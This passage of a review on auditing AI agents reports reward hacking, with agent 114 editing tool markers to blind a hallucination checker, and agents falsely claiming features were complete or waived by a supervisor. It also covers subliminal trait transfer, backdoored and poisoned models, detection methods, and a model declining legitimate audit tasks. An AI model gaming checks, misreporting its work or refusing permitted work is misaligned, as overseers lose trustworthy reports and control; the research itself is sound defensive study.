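An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how an auditor can use these records. When a conversation got very long, the model in their agents sometimes wrote a fake tool call and fake results instead of running the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers started a separate search for agents that didn't do this.

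To detect imaginary tool calls, the program added special markers to the conversation whenever a tool actually ran. A model that made up a call would usually imitate the markers too, so a checker looked for them in the model's own text. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for having no imitated markers and one for using tools in every call.

One agent scored 1.67 by honest means. Another, number 114 in the archive, reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Zhang and colleagues traced its score to the second modification, which looked roughly like this:

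```diff
- output.append({TOOL_USED_MARKER: tool_name})
+ # Use structured format instead of text markers
+ output.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": tool_name}})
```

The conversation contained no markers for the model to imitate, so the checker found nothing, but the model could still invent tool calls. The agent's instructions had prohibited changing the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agent. They found that cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

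Zhang and colleagues caught this themselves, though they don't report how long it took. The agent was already in the archive with the top score by the time anyone looked. The diff made the problem easy to explain, but only to someone who knew how the checker worked. Anyone else would have taken the change for routine tidying, as the comment suggests. An auditor of a machine-written program therefore needs to read the scoring code too, and to look closely at any edit that changes what information reaches the scorer.

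### A 40-line program after forty edits

The invented program below runs the booking agent. It is 40 lines long, counting blank ones.

```python
import json
from model import ask
from tools import ToolError, book, search

PROMPT = """You are a booking assistant for a travel company.
Call a tool to search for flights or to book one.
If a booking fails, tell the customer that it failed."""

MAX_STEPS = 12

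def run_tool(call):
    """Run one tool call and report what happened."""
    try:
        if call["tool"] == "search":
            data = search(call["query"])
        elif call["tool"] == "book":
            data = book(call["flight"])
        else:
            return {"status": "failed", "reason": "no such tool"}
        return {"status": "ok", "data": data}
    except ToolError as error:
        return {"status": "failed", "reason": str(error)}

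def answer(message):
    """Reply to one customer message."""
    history = [message]
    for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
        output = ask(PROMPT, history)
        if "reply" in output:
            return output["reply"]

        # The model asked for a tool, so run it
        # and show the model the result.
        result = run_tool(output)
        history.append(json.dumps(output))
        history.append(json.dumps(result))

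    return "I could not finish this. A colleague will call you."
```

A programmer could review this code in a few minutes and be sure that the agent has two tools, that it calls the model at most 12 times per message, and that if a booking fails, the next call to the model includes the failure and the reason for it. The prompt includes an instruction to pass this on to the customer, but the code doesn't determine whether the model will do so.

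Now suppose an automated search has made forty edits, each of which raised the score on the company's tests. The program is several hundred lines long. These are the parts that matter here, with comments showing when each one arrived:

```python
BASE = """You are a booking assistant for a travel company.
Call a tool to search for flights or to book one.
If a booking fails, tell the customer that it failed."""
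STYLE = "Be confident. Do not dwell on technical problems."   # edit 8
ONCE = "Never book twice. Treat a booking you sent as made."  # edit 31
USE_PLANNER = False                                           # edit 22

def build_prompt(message):
    parts = [BASE, STYLE]
    if USE_PLANNER:                                           # edit 15
        parts.append(make_plan(message))
    if "book" in message.lower():                             # edit 31
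        parts.append(ONCE)
    return "\n".join(parts)

def trim(history):                                            # edit 26
    """Drop dead ends from long histories to save tokens."""
    if len(history) < 10:
        return history
    return [h for h in history if '"status": "failed"' not in h]
```

The main loop now calls `ask(build_prompt(message), trim(history))`.

Edit 15 added the planner and edit 22 switched it off, but nobody removed the code, so every reviewer has to work out that it never runs. The three pieces of the prompt also overlap. Under one, the model must report failed bookings; under another, it must not dwell on problems; and under the third, it must treat any booking it has sent as made.

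The serious fault comes from edits 26 and 31, each made for a good reason. Edit 26 removes results with the status "failed" from long conversations, because searches that find no flights return that status and keeping them costs money without helping. But failed bookings have the same status. Once the agent has made five tool calls, the history has 11 entries and `trim` removes every failure from it. After a failed booking, the history then shows the request but no error, and edit 31, added because some customers had ended up with two tickets, instructs the model to treat the booking as made. The agent will probably tell the customer that the flight is booked.

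If 2% of conversations include a failed booking and 5% of those reach five tool calls, the fault occurs in one conversation in a thousand. A test set of 200 conversations would have an 18% chance of including at least one case. Reading each edit as it arrived might not have helped, since the two edits cause the fault only in combination. Forty edits form 780 pairs, and no one will review them all.

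*Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a search that checks whether a proposed change is active before scoring it, to keep out useless code. This check would stop an edit that never ran, but it would not have stopped the planner, because the planner was active until a later edit switched it off.

Real searches also produce code with rare conditions. One of Zhang and colleagues' agents rewrote its file editor so that it could change individual lines, and added a safety check that rejects an edit if the old and new versions of the file are less than 30% similar, if the number of lines changes by more than half, or if the first three or last three lines are less than 70% similar. An agent that tried to add a three-line copyright notice at the top of a file would usually fail, even though the change is harmless. Another agent in the same archive used a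 much simpler design, which replaces text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Many later improvements built on that version, so a search doesn't always favor complicated code.

### What people understand of code they didn't write

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand programs that an agent wrote for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed them the changes. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions about their own program and then added features to it without the agent.

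The agent's users finished the game faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large difference. They also did little better at extending their programs, even though they started with better ones.

Students who used the agent did worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for, but not clearly worse on questions about how the page would behave if a certain piece of code changed. The latter questions matter for auditing because they are the study's closest test of whether people can predict the effect of an edit. Each student answered only about three of them, so this is weak evidence that students who use the agent keep that skill.

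Balepur and colleagues also compared students by how they reviewed the agent's edits. Students who used several methods appear in more than one row.

| How the student handled edits | Students | Comprehension score | Background quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Rejected them or changed them by hand | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
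| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Going through the files one at a time may well help, but there were only seven of these students, and they already knew more about web programming. Even they understood less than the average chatbot user. Students with shorter main files scored higher, which supports keeping agent programs small. Surprisingly, students whose code had fewer comments also scored higher.

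The students didn't know that anyone would test their understanding, and a professional reviewer would presumably try harder. But the students had asked for each change and knew what it was meant to do. Someone who reviews the output of an automated search starts without that knowledge.

### Programs that pass their tests but don't work

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Separate agents designed, wrote and audited each program. When tested with large amounts of random input, the finished programs were typically at least as reliable as the versions people had written.

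Getting to that point was easy for the small programs, which had as few as 412 lines. For the largest, with 14,000 to 20,000 lines, the hard part was finding out whether the code worked, not writing it. In the agents' version of `less`, a program for viewing text files, the program accepted and stored eleven options but never used them. The fault went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

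The agents' version of `make`, which builds software from source code, did even worse. It passed more than 20 rounds of audits and all the tests the agents had written, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software with it. Adding the missing features took about another week.

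The agents' reports were unreliable. Some agents declared features complete when they had written only a placeholder, and others skipped features and claimed that the human supervisor had agreed to omit them. An auditor who relied on a machine-written summary of these programs would have believed that the missing features were present or that the supervisor had waived them.

AI agents did the audits, so the study doesn't show what careful human readers would have missed. A person who checked where the program used each option would probably have found the eleven dead ones. But `less` has a long manual to check against, while an agent program produced by an automated search usually has only the description that the search generated.

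### How much code people have time to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the company had met its target.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
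|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share in which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved more of the others without comment. Together, the growth in pull requests and the falling share of human reviews imply that there were roughly nine times as many changes that no colleague had looked at.

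He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not have to fix AI-written code unusually often. These measures are crude, though, because a team can reverse a change only after noticing a problem. A booking agent could mislead one customer in a thousand for months before anyone noticed.

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents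 were in use, and it later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.

These studies all examine ordinary software, where a person usually asked for the change. In a search like Zhang and colleagues', no one requests the change, and the search can generate a new version of the program at any time.

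### Whether human review gives any assurance

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review of agent-written code provides "no genuine assurance". A model can write hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error. Finding it would take more analysis than a person can do by reading a diff, so reviewers approve the change because it looks plausible and the tests pass. Monperrus adds that people can't keep up with the volume, and that companies would do better to have independent agents review the code. People would still decide whether to approve high-risk changes, new designs, and code for which the law requires someone to be accountable.

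This is a position paper with no new data. The silent approvals that He and colleagues found are consistent with its argument, but some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. Monperrus also cites older research at Microsoft, which concluded that reviewers rarely caught deep logical errors even when people wrote the code, so it is hard to blame AI for the whole problem.

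However, "no genuine assurance" is too strong for agent programs. Agent 114 had a perfect score, but its diff showed exactly how it had cheated. Testers can also use the code to decide what to test. Anyone who reads `trim` can see that the program behaves differently once the history has ten entries, and can write a test for a failed booking on either side of that limit. An adapter with the same fault would have no such line to read, so a tester would have to guess that the length of the conversation mattered.

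Developers have tried to make this kind of reading more practical by keeping changes small. *MoMHa* allows one structural change per round, from a fixed list. *HarnessCompass* (2026) restricts what the search may edit and improves different kinds of component separately so that the changes don't interfere. *RobustSGPO* (2026) decides which part of the program to change, and whether to add or remove something, before a model writes the edit. It also describes AHE, a system that links every change to a prediction of what it will improve. For edit 26, the prediction might have been that long conversations would cost less. A reviewer could then have asked why the edit also affected failed bookings. Small changes are easier to understand, but edits 26 and 31 were both small, so someone also has to reread the whole program from time to time.

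Better tests would help with faults that come from combinations of edits. *StarHarness* (2026) divides its tasks into three sets. The model that proposes changes can see the first set, the second is hidden from it and used to choose which changes to keep, and the third is reserved for the final evaluation. This makes it harder for a search to succeed by memorizing the tests, but it wouldn't expose the booking fault if all three sets consisted of short conversations. Shafique and colleagues made progress with `make` when they stopped relying on tests derived from the manual and used the program for real work. For the booking agent, a tester could make the booking fail at the first tool call, then the second, and so on until the fifth test exposed the fault.

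Monperrus's own solution, automated review, has limits too. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to software projects, five in each. Every change broke documented behavior while the existing tests still passed. For example, one program that should have counted only exact matches began accepting similar answers. Eight current models then compared the documentation with the code. The best result on any of the three measures was 0.73 out of 1, and several models scored below 0.2 on at least one. Organizing the evidence for the models first improved the results in most cases. However, the models had to search whole projects, and a reviewer with a diff would have much less to search.

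Automated reviewers can also be wrong about what they find. One audit in Shafique and colleagues' study reported that `grep`, a text search program, should reject negative limits on the number of results. An agent made the change, and the next audit correctly reported it as a mistake, because the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. Monperrus accepts that a model may silently approve a faulty change, and that it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code if both are from the same family. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent reviewers, possibly running on different models, to agree.

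For now, many developers use AI to help with code review rather than to do it for them. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid. Checking takes time, so automated review saves reviewers less time than one might expect from the number of comments it produces.

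## What can be read from a weight update

Nobody can review an adapter line by line like code, but an auditor usually has more than its weights to work with. A company that trains its own booking agent, for example, also has the training data, the original model, and computers that can run the model before and after training. Researchers have built auditing methods around each of these.

| What the auditor examines | What the auditor needs | What the method produces |
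|---|---|---|
| The training data | The data | An opinion about what the data would teach |
| A prompt that explains the data | The data and the original model's weights | A prompt in words |
| Activity inside the model before and after training | Both models, and the means to run them | Differences, which another model may put into words |
| The trained model's description of its own update | Its weights, and an introspector trained on many similar models | A sentence or two |
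| Statistics of the update | Both sets of weights, and updates of known kinds for comparison | A score |
| The raw numbers | The weights and a very capable language model | A verdict with reasons |

Unlike a text diff, none of these gives a complete list of what changed.

### Reading the training data

An auditor can start with the training data, which is usually text. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how much an auditor can learn from it. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, rated the risk of fine-tuned models from 0 to 10. Eight of the models came from known attacks on services that let customers fine-tune a company's model, and five were harmless. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

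The attacks were hard to spot because each training example looked harmless on its own. One dataset taught the model a cipher, and the model then gave dangerous answers only to requests written in that cipher.

When the agent could only read training examples, it caught the attack in 23.1% of audits, at a threshold that produced false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models. When it could only talk to the models, it caught 1.4%, because it had no clues about what to ask. With both kinds of access it caught 20.3%, and 47.7% when it could also run a standard safety test adapted to the attack it suspected. The agent used the examples to work out what to try. In some audits, it learned the cipher from the examples, sent the model a dangerous request in it, and decoded the reply.

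Bad examples are also harder to find in a large dataset. In another attack, only 1% of the examples were bad, and an agent that looked at a few examples usually missed them. The agent succeeded after other models had summarized the whole dataset in pieces. A company auditing the booking agent knows which conversations included a failed booking, so it could more simply sort those by the grader's score and read the highest-scoring ones.

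### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Sometimes reading every line isn't enough, because training can pass on a trait that the data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
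2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any badly formatted answers.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on these sequences. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Numbers can carry a preference. Suppose the prompt about cats raises the probability that the teacher continues a certain sequence with a 7 from 25% to 30%. Nobody could detect this from a few answers. But a typical set of 10,000 answers given with the prompt would be about 6 × 10²⁷ times more probable with the prompt than without it. Training adjusts the student to make the data more probable, and moving toward a love of cats is one way to do that.

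Other researchers have passed on more serious traits than a favorite animal in the same way, including opinions of political figures and misaligned behavior. Language models that inspected the number sequences could not identify the animal. Egler and colleagues' agent caught subliminal learning less often than any other attack. When it did flag the attack, it often gave the wrong reason, mistaking an instruction to reply with only the numbers for an attempt to disable the model's safeguards.

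The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student started as the same model. Companies often have an existing model write their training data, so this could easily happen by accident. If a travel company trained a new booking agent on conversations written by an old one that hid failed bookings, the new agent might still learn to hide them even if the company removed every conversation about a failed booking.

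### Searching for the prompt behind the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a method called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) that looks for the system prompt that best explains the data. Write θ₀ for the original model's weights, x for a query in the data and y for the response. SALVE tries to find the prompt s that minimizes

L(s) = average of −ln p(y | x, s; θ₀).

Fine-tuning minimizes the same quantity by changing the weights. SALVE leaves the weights alone and changes the prompt.

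If the data came from a teacher with the system prompt s\*, the expected loss splits into two parts:

L(s) = E_x [ H( p(·|x, s\*) ) ] + E_x [ KL( p(·|x, s\*) ‖ p(·|x, s) ) ].

H is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which measures how random they are and doesn't depend on s. The other part is the same kind of divergence that Wahi uses to measure how much an update changes an agent's behavior. This divergence is never negative and equals zero when s = s\*, so no prompt can fit the data better than the one that produced it. Another prompt could fit equally well only if it gave each response the same probability as s\* does. Hu and colleagues rule this out by extending a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under mild conditions, different inputs almost surely produce different activity inside a model.

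The argument assumes unlimited, unfiltered data. It also applies only to the best possible prompt, which nobody knows how to find. A prompt that explains the data almost as well could have a completely different meaning.

SALVE approximates the best prompt in three steps:

1. **Train a soft prompt.** SALVE puts 128 trainable vectors where the system prompt would be and adjusts them by gradient descent until they explain the data as well as possible.
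2. **Ask for it in words.** With the vectors in place, the same model receives a request to repeat its system prompt and nothing else. This often works, although nobody fully understands why. At other times, the model falls back on a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant."
3. **Search over sentences.** The model writes 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts. SALVE uses each of the 64 results as the actual system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds, it returns the prompt with the lowest loss.

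This kind of search, which extends several promising candidates at once, is called beam search. It helps here because the loss of a prompt's opening sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole prompt.

Hu and colleagues compared SALVE with other text optimizers on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They ran each optimizer five times for each of four animals. The last column shows how often the model named the animal as its favorite when given the recovered prompt.

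| Prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal | Preference for the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| Model's default prompt | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

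In OPRO, a language model (here GPT-5.4 mini) reads examples and earlier scores and proposes new prompts. One of its prompts for the cat data began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver." This describes the data sensibly but misses the trait a model learns from it. Biddulph and Carroll's method, which has GEPA imitate a trained model, also depends on a language model reading examples, so it would probably miss a subliminal trait too.

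GCG, the gradient-guided discrete search described earlier, produced gibberish prompts that closed 43% of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the real one. These prompts hardly changed the model's favorite animal, so they must have captured some pattern in the numbers but not the preference. GBDA, which trains a probability for each possible token, reached almost the same loss as LARGO, SALVE's predecessor, but its prompts never named the animal. An auditor therefore can't tell from a low loss that a prompt has captured the trait. It would help to run the model with the recovered prompt on questions unrelated to the data, as Hu and colleagues did.

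SALVE's beam search was not always necessary. Generating the same number of complete prompts and keeping the best one also produced a prompt that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. In harder settings, beam search found more interpretable prompts.

### When the data and the trained model disagree

SALVE examines what a dataset could teach, which may differ from what a model learned from it. With four open models, it reliably recovered the animal even from data that barely affected the student. For example, both Llama students showed almost no new preference after training, so an auditor who relied on SALVE alone would have flagged two models that had barely changed.

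However, the alarm would have been useful if the company planned to train again, because a dataset that was harmless in one training run could do harm in the next. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens or emojis to the Llama students' system prompt, the students picked up the preference from the same data. Training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, had a similar effect.

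When Hu and colleagues mixed the data with unrelated numbers, the two measurements agreed better. SALVE began to name the animal at about the dilution where the students began to prefer it.

SALVE did worse when the researchers created the teacher's preference by adding a vector to its internal activity, which left no prompt to recover. It named the animal much less often, and its successful prompts were less fluent. In about a third of all runs, it tried a prompt that named the animal but chose another that explained the numbers better. This test is the closest to auditing an adapter, since an adapter isn't a prompt either. A company could have its trained booking agent write responses and use SALVE to look for a prompt that explains them, but some effects of training may be impossible to express in a prompt.

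Hu and colleagues also tried real data from a collection of 740,000 response pairs, with the better response in each pair marked. They chose 25,000 pairs for which a prompt asking for extreme flattery made a model favor the marked response more strongly. The pairs looked unrelated to flattery, but training on them made five models more sycophantic. They also chose a set that made models more misaligned. To judge SALVE's prompts, they asked an AI auditor to read each one and predict five ways training might change a model.

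For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the auditor could usually identify the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the prompts were nearly always generic, so SALVE rarely raised a false alarm. But some recovered prompts contained invented details. One included a promise never to say anything negative about people, followed by a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs." A reader who didn't already know that the trait was flattery would have to test both.

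### Comparing activity before and after training

Model diffing often compares what happens inside the two models when they run. In a simple version, the auditor gives both models the same text, records the activations (the numbers each layer computes), and subtracts one set from the other. If training has made the model favor cats, the difference may point toward cats even when the text is unrelated to animals. Hu and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues found subliminal traits clearly visible in such differences, so this method can reveal traits that reading the data misses.

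The differences are still numbers, and someone has to interpret them. Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Boëlle and colleagues point out that these oracles read only one layer. An introspector is part of the model it describes and can use all the layers. With either tool, the auditor also has to choose which text to run the model on. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, its activity on other text may look normal.

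Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with others in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They tested CANARY, which looks for differences in activity, on models trained either to comply with harmful requests or to do something harmless. CANARY's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful model a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. Guessing would give 0.5. Bao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt CANARY to their tests, so CANARY's developers might have gotten better results.

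### Training a model to describe its own update

Boëlle and colleagues work on introspectors, which are adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe its own training. These introspectors are based on Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method by Goel and colleagues. WaXup improves on that method by adding training cases made from averaged models.

In the original test, each fine-tuned model behaved like a fan of some topic, such as Star Wars, but only when a prompt began with a secret phrase. The introspector was trained on 4,660 of these models and then had to name the topics of 100 new ones. Its answers scored close to the maximum on a five-point scale, even without WaXup. This is impressive because an auditor who questioned the models without the phrase would have learned nothing. However, every model had been trained in the same format, so the introspector had to identify only the topic and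 not the kind of secret.

Boëlle and colleagues also used 987 more realistic tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. WaXup raised the average grade from 3.95 to 4.24 in one comparison and from 4.53 to 4.78 in another. The test models were new, but the introspector had seen descriptions of all their tasks during training. High grades therefore show that it could recognize those tasks in the weights of new models, but an auditor would also need it to describe tasks it had never encountered.

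### Measuring the update

TRACE, proposed by Bao and colleagues, examines a weight update without running the model, by comparing it with reference updates. The researchers first train three kinds of reference updates from the same original model. One kind teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, another to refuse them, and the third to do ordinary useful tasks. They average the harmful updates into μ_C, and combine the averages of the other two kinds into μ_N.

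For an unknown update ΔW, TRACE finds the two non-negative numbers that make

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

as accurate as possible, then computes the score

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

If the best fit had γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9, the score would be 0.25. Models trained on a larger share of harmful data get higher scores, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful. For an adapter, ΔW is the product BA times a constant, so changing B and A without changing their product doesn't affect the score.

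The table compares TRACE's AUROC with CANARY's and with a simple measure of how large the update is.

| Test | Size of update | CANARY | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data source as the references | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Same requests, compliance or refusal | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Different source of harmful data | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Entirely new data | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The comparison between compliance and refusal is the most convincing. Both sets of models had trained on the same harmful requests, so TRACE must have detected how the models learned to respond to them. Its scores also rose with the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the researchers attacked the models (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93).

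TRACE did badly on backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only after a trigger. Bao and colleagues trained models to write toxic text when a certain word appeared. The models almost always did so with the trigger, and in at most 0.5% of cases without it. TRACE's AUROC on these models was 0.23, so it usually rated the backdoored models as safer than the harmless ones. Adding reference updates with the same backdoor raised the AUROC to 0.72, but it ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across models.

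An auditor therefore has to know what to look for before training the references. To check the booking agent, the company would have to train several adapters that hide failed bookings and several that don't. An auditor who already suspected this behavior could make the booking tool fail and read the agent's reply, which would take much less work. TRACE makes more sense for screening many models for a known kind of harm, though the auditor still needs a trusted copy of the original model. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses, so TRACE may not work on models trained on ratings or with RL.

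### Asking a frontier model to read the numbers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write working weights for small neural networks and explain what other networks did by reading their weights. They called this weight-space programming and suggested that it could find hidden problems in a model without running it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days testing these claims for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They confirmed the main results but found them less useful for auditing than they sound.

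Astra correctly named the game a small network played in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, Astra's accuracy fell to chance, so it was using the weights. But most of the information was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board, and a person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap of that layer.

The researchers then trained networks on versions of games that Astra couldn't have seen. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player whacks a mole by standing still. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. An auditor needs to know what the network does, and Astra got that wrong.

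Networks written by language models are much easier to read. Astra's network for Breakout used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and these in effect acted as on/off switches. Two models independently translated it into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Ordinary training uses nearly all the weights, so this is probably weak evidence about how easy an adapter is to read.

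In a more realistic audit, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights, as text, of pairs of language models or adapters. They told it that one of each pair was poisoned or malicious and asked which. Astra could read files and take notes but couldn't run code.

| Pair | Astra's correct choices |
|---|---|
| Clean model, and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Clean model, and the same model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
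| Harmless adapter, and one that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless adapter, and one with a backdoor | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Someone guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so that result isn't good evidence of any ability. They would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time. But the researchers had only two malicious adapters and two harmless ones, so the 32 attempts reused the same four files, and Astra may have noticed something peculiar to them.

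The poisoned models wrote gibberish after a certain keyword, but Astra never identified a trigger or described what a malicious model did. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra detected that the model had learned something about a few rare tokens, which probably came from the gibberish, and misidentified them as the trigger. For the model poisoned later, it mostly reported, wrongly, that training had taught the model to stop early. An auditor relying on these descriptions would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

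The two language models had 190 million parameters each, and the adapters were for a model with 800 million. These models are much smaller than the ones behind most current agents. Goworek and colleagues also warn that AI models wrote most of their code and that nobody has independently reviewed it.

### Seeing the weights or being able to calculate

A model may explain a network correctly for reasons other than being able to see its weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) separated the effect of weight access from other possible reasons. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated hospital patients and planted a relationship in most of them, such as a sharp rise in risk when a laboratory value passed a threshold. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to explain each network.

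Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and found one type of relationship in only one of three attempts. It often wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. When Liu and Yang let it run numerical code, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It also raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted.

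In 18 of these 60 attempts, the code could get the network's predictions but couldn't see its weights. Astra did just as well in those 18, where it chose inputs and looked for patterns in the results.

Another network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. When Astra could run calculations, it found this group in all six attempts, again with or without the weights. It also raised one false alarm in six attempts on an unbiased network. A short program that searched through possible groups found nearly the same group in under a second, although its designers knew what kind of group to look for.

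Astra's willingness to attempt a task depended heavily on its instructions. With a one-sentence system prompt, it declined 17 of 21 auditing and repair tasks, usually saying that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang replaced that prompt with a paragraph telling Astra to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. An auditor who counted refusals as clean results would have missed the problem in most of those cases.

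Access to weights can still help in other cases. These networks had at most 20 inputs, and their predictions changed smoothly, so a tester could cover the possibilities fairly well. A language model can receive any text, and a tester could ask it millions of questions without ever using the word that triggers a backdoor. The weights contain some trace of that word, but neither TRACE nor Astra could find it.

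### Audits in which nothing may be wrong

In several of these experiments, the auditor knew there was something to find. Someone checking an ordinary update doesn't know whether there is a problem or what form it would take.

In AuditBench, a set of test models by Sheshadri and colleagues, the problem is harder to identify. The set contains 56 versions of the open model Qwen3-14B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each further trained not to admit the behavior when asked. Boëlle and colleagues trained introspectors on 520 other models, then asked each AuditBench model 50 questions about what it had learned.

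WaXup raised the share of answers that named the right behavior by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. On the models that were hardest to question, it raised the share by only 0.36 points, to between 8% and 9%. An average of 20% could mean that the introspector was right about every model a fifth of the time, in which case an auditor might find the truth by repeating the question and looking for an answer that recurs. It could also mean that the introspector was nearly always right about a fifth of the models, and then repeating the question would be useless for most of them. The score counts only correct descriptions of real behaviors, so it doesn't measure how often an introspector would report a problem in a model that has none.

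Egler and colleagues' test does include innocent models. With every tool they had built, their agent caught 56.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught only 6.2% when they allowed no false alarms, because it gave an innocent model the same high scores as many of the attacks. A second agent, which reviewed ten separate audits, caught 49.4% with no false alarms using only the data and conversations with the models. A single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%. These rates are imprecise because they come from 100 audits of just five innocent models.

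Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones when most updates are harmless. Suppose a company checks 10,000 updates, of which 100 are malicious. At these rates, the agent would catch 56 of the malicious updates and miss 44. It would also flag 99 harmless ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and some of the false alarms came from the agent noticing this. Egler and colleagues had to treat these findings as mistakes because nobody had intended the harm, but a company would probably want to know about them. Egler and colleagues also assumed that the original model was harmless, so their method, like a prompt diff, could miss harmful behavior the model already had.

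Agents newer than the one Egler and colleagues used would probably catch more attacks, but they might also be better at talking a harmless model into misbehaving. Egler and colleagues describe this as a limit of the whole approach.

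## How much of an agent's behavior its prompts and code account for

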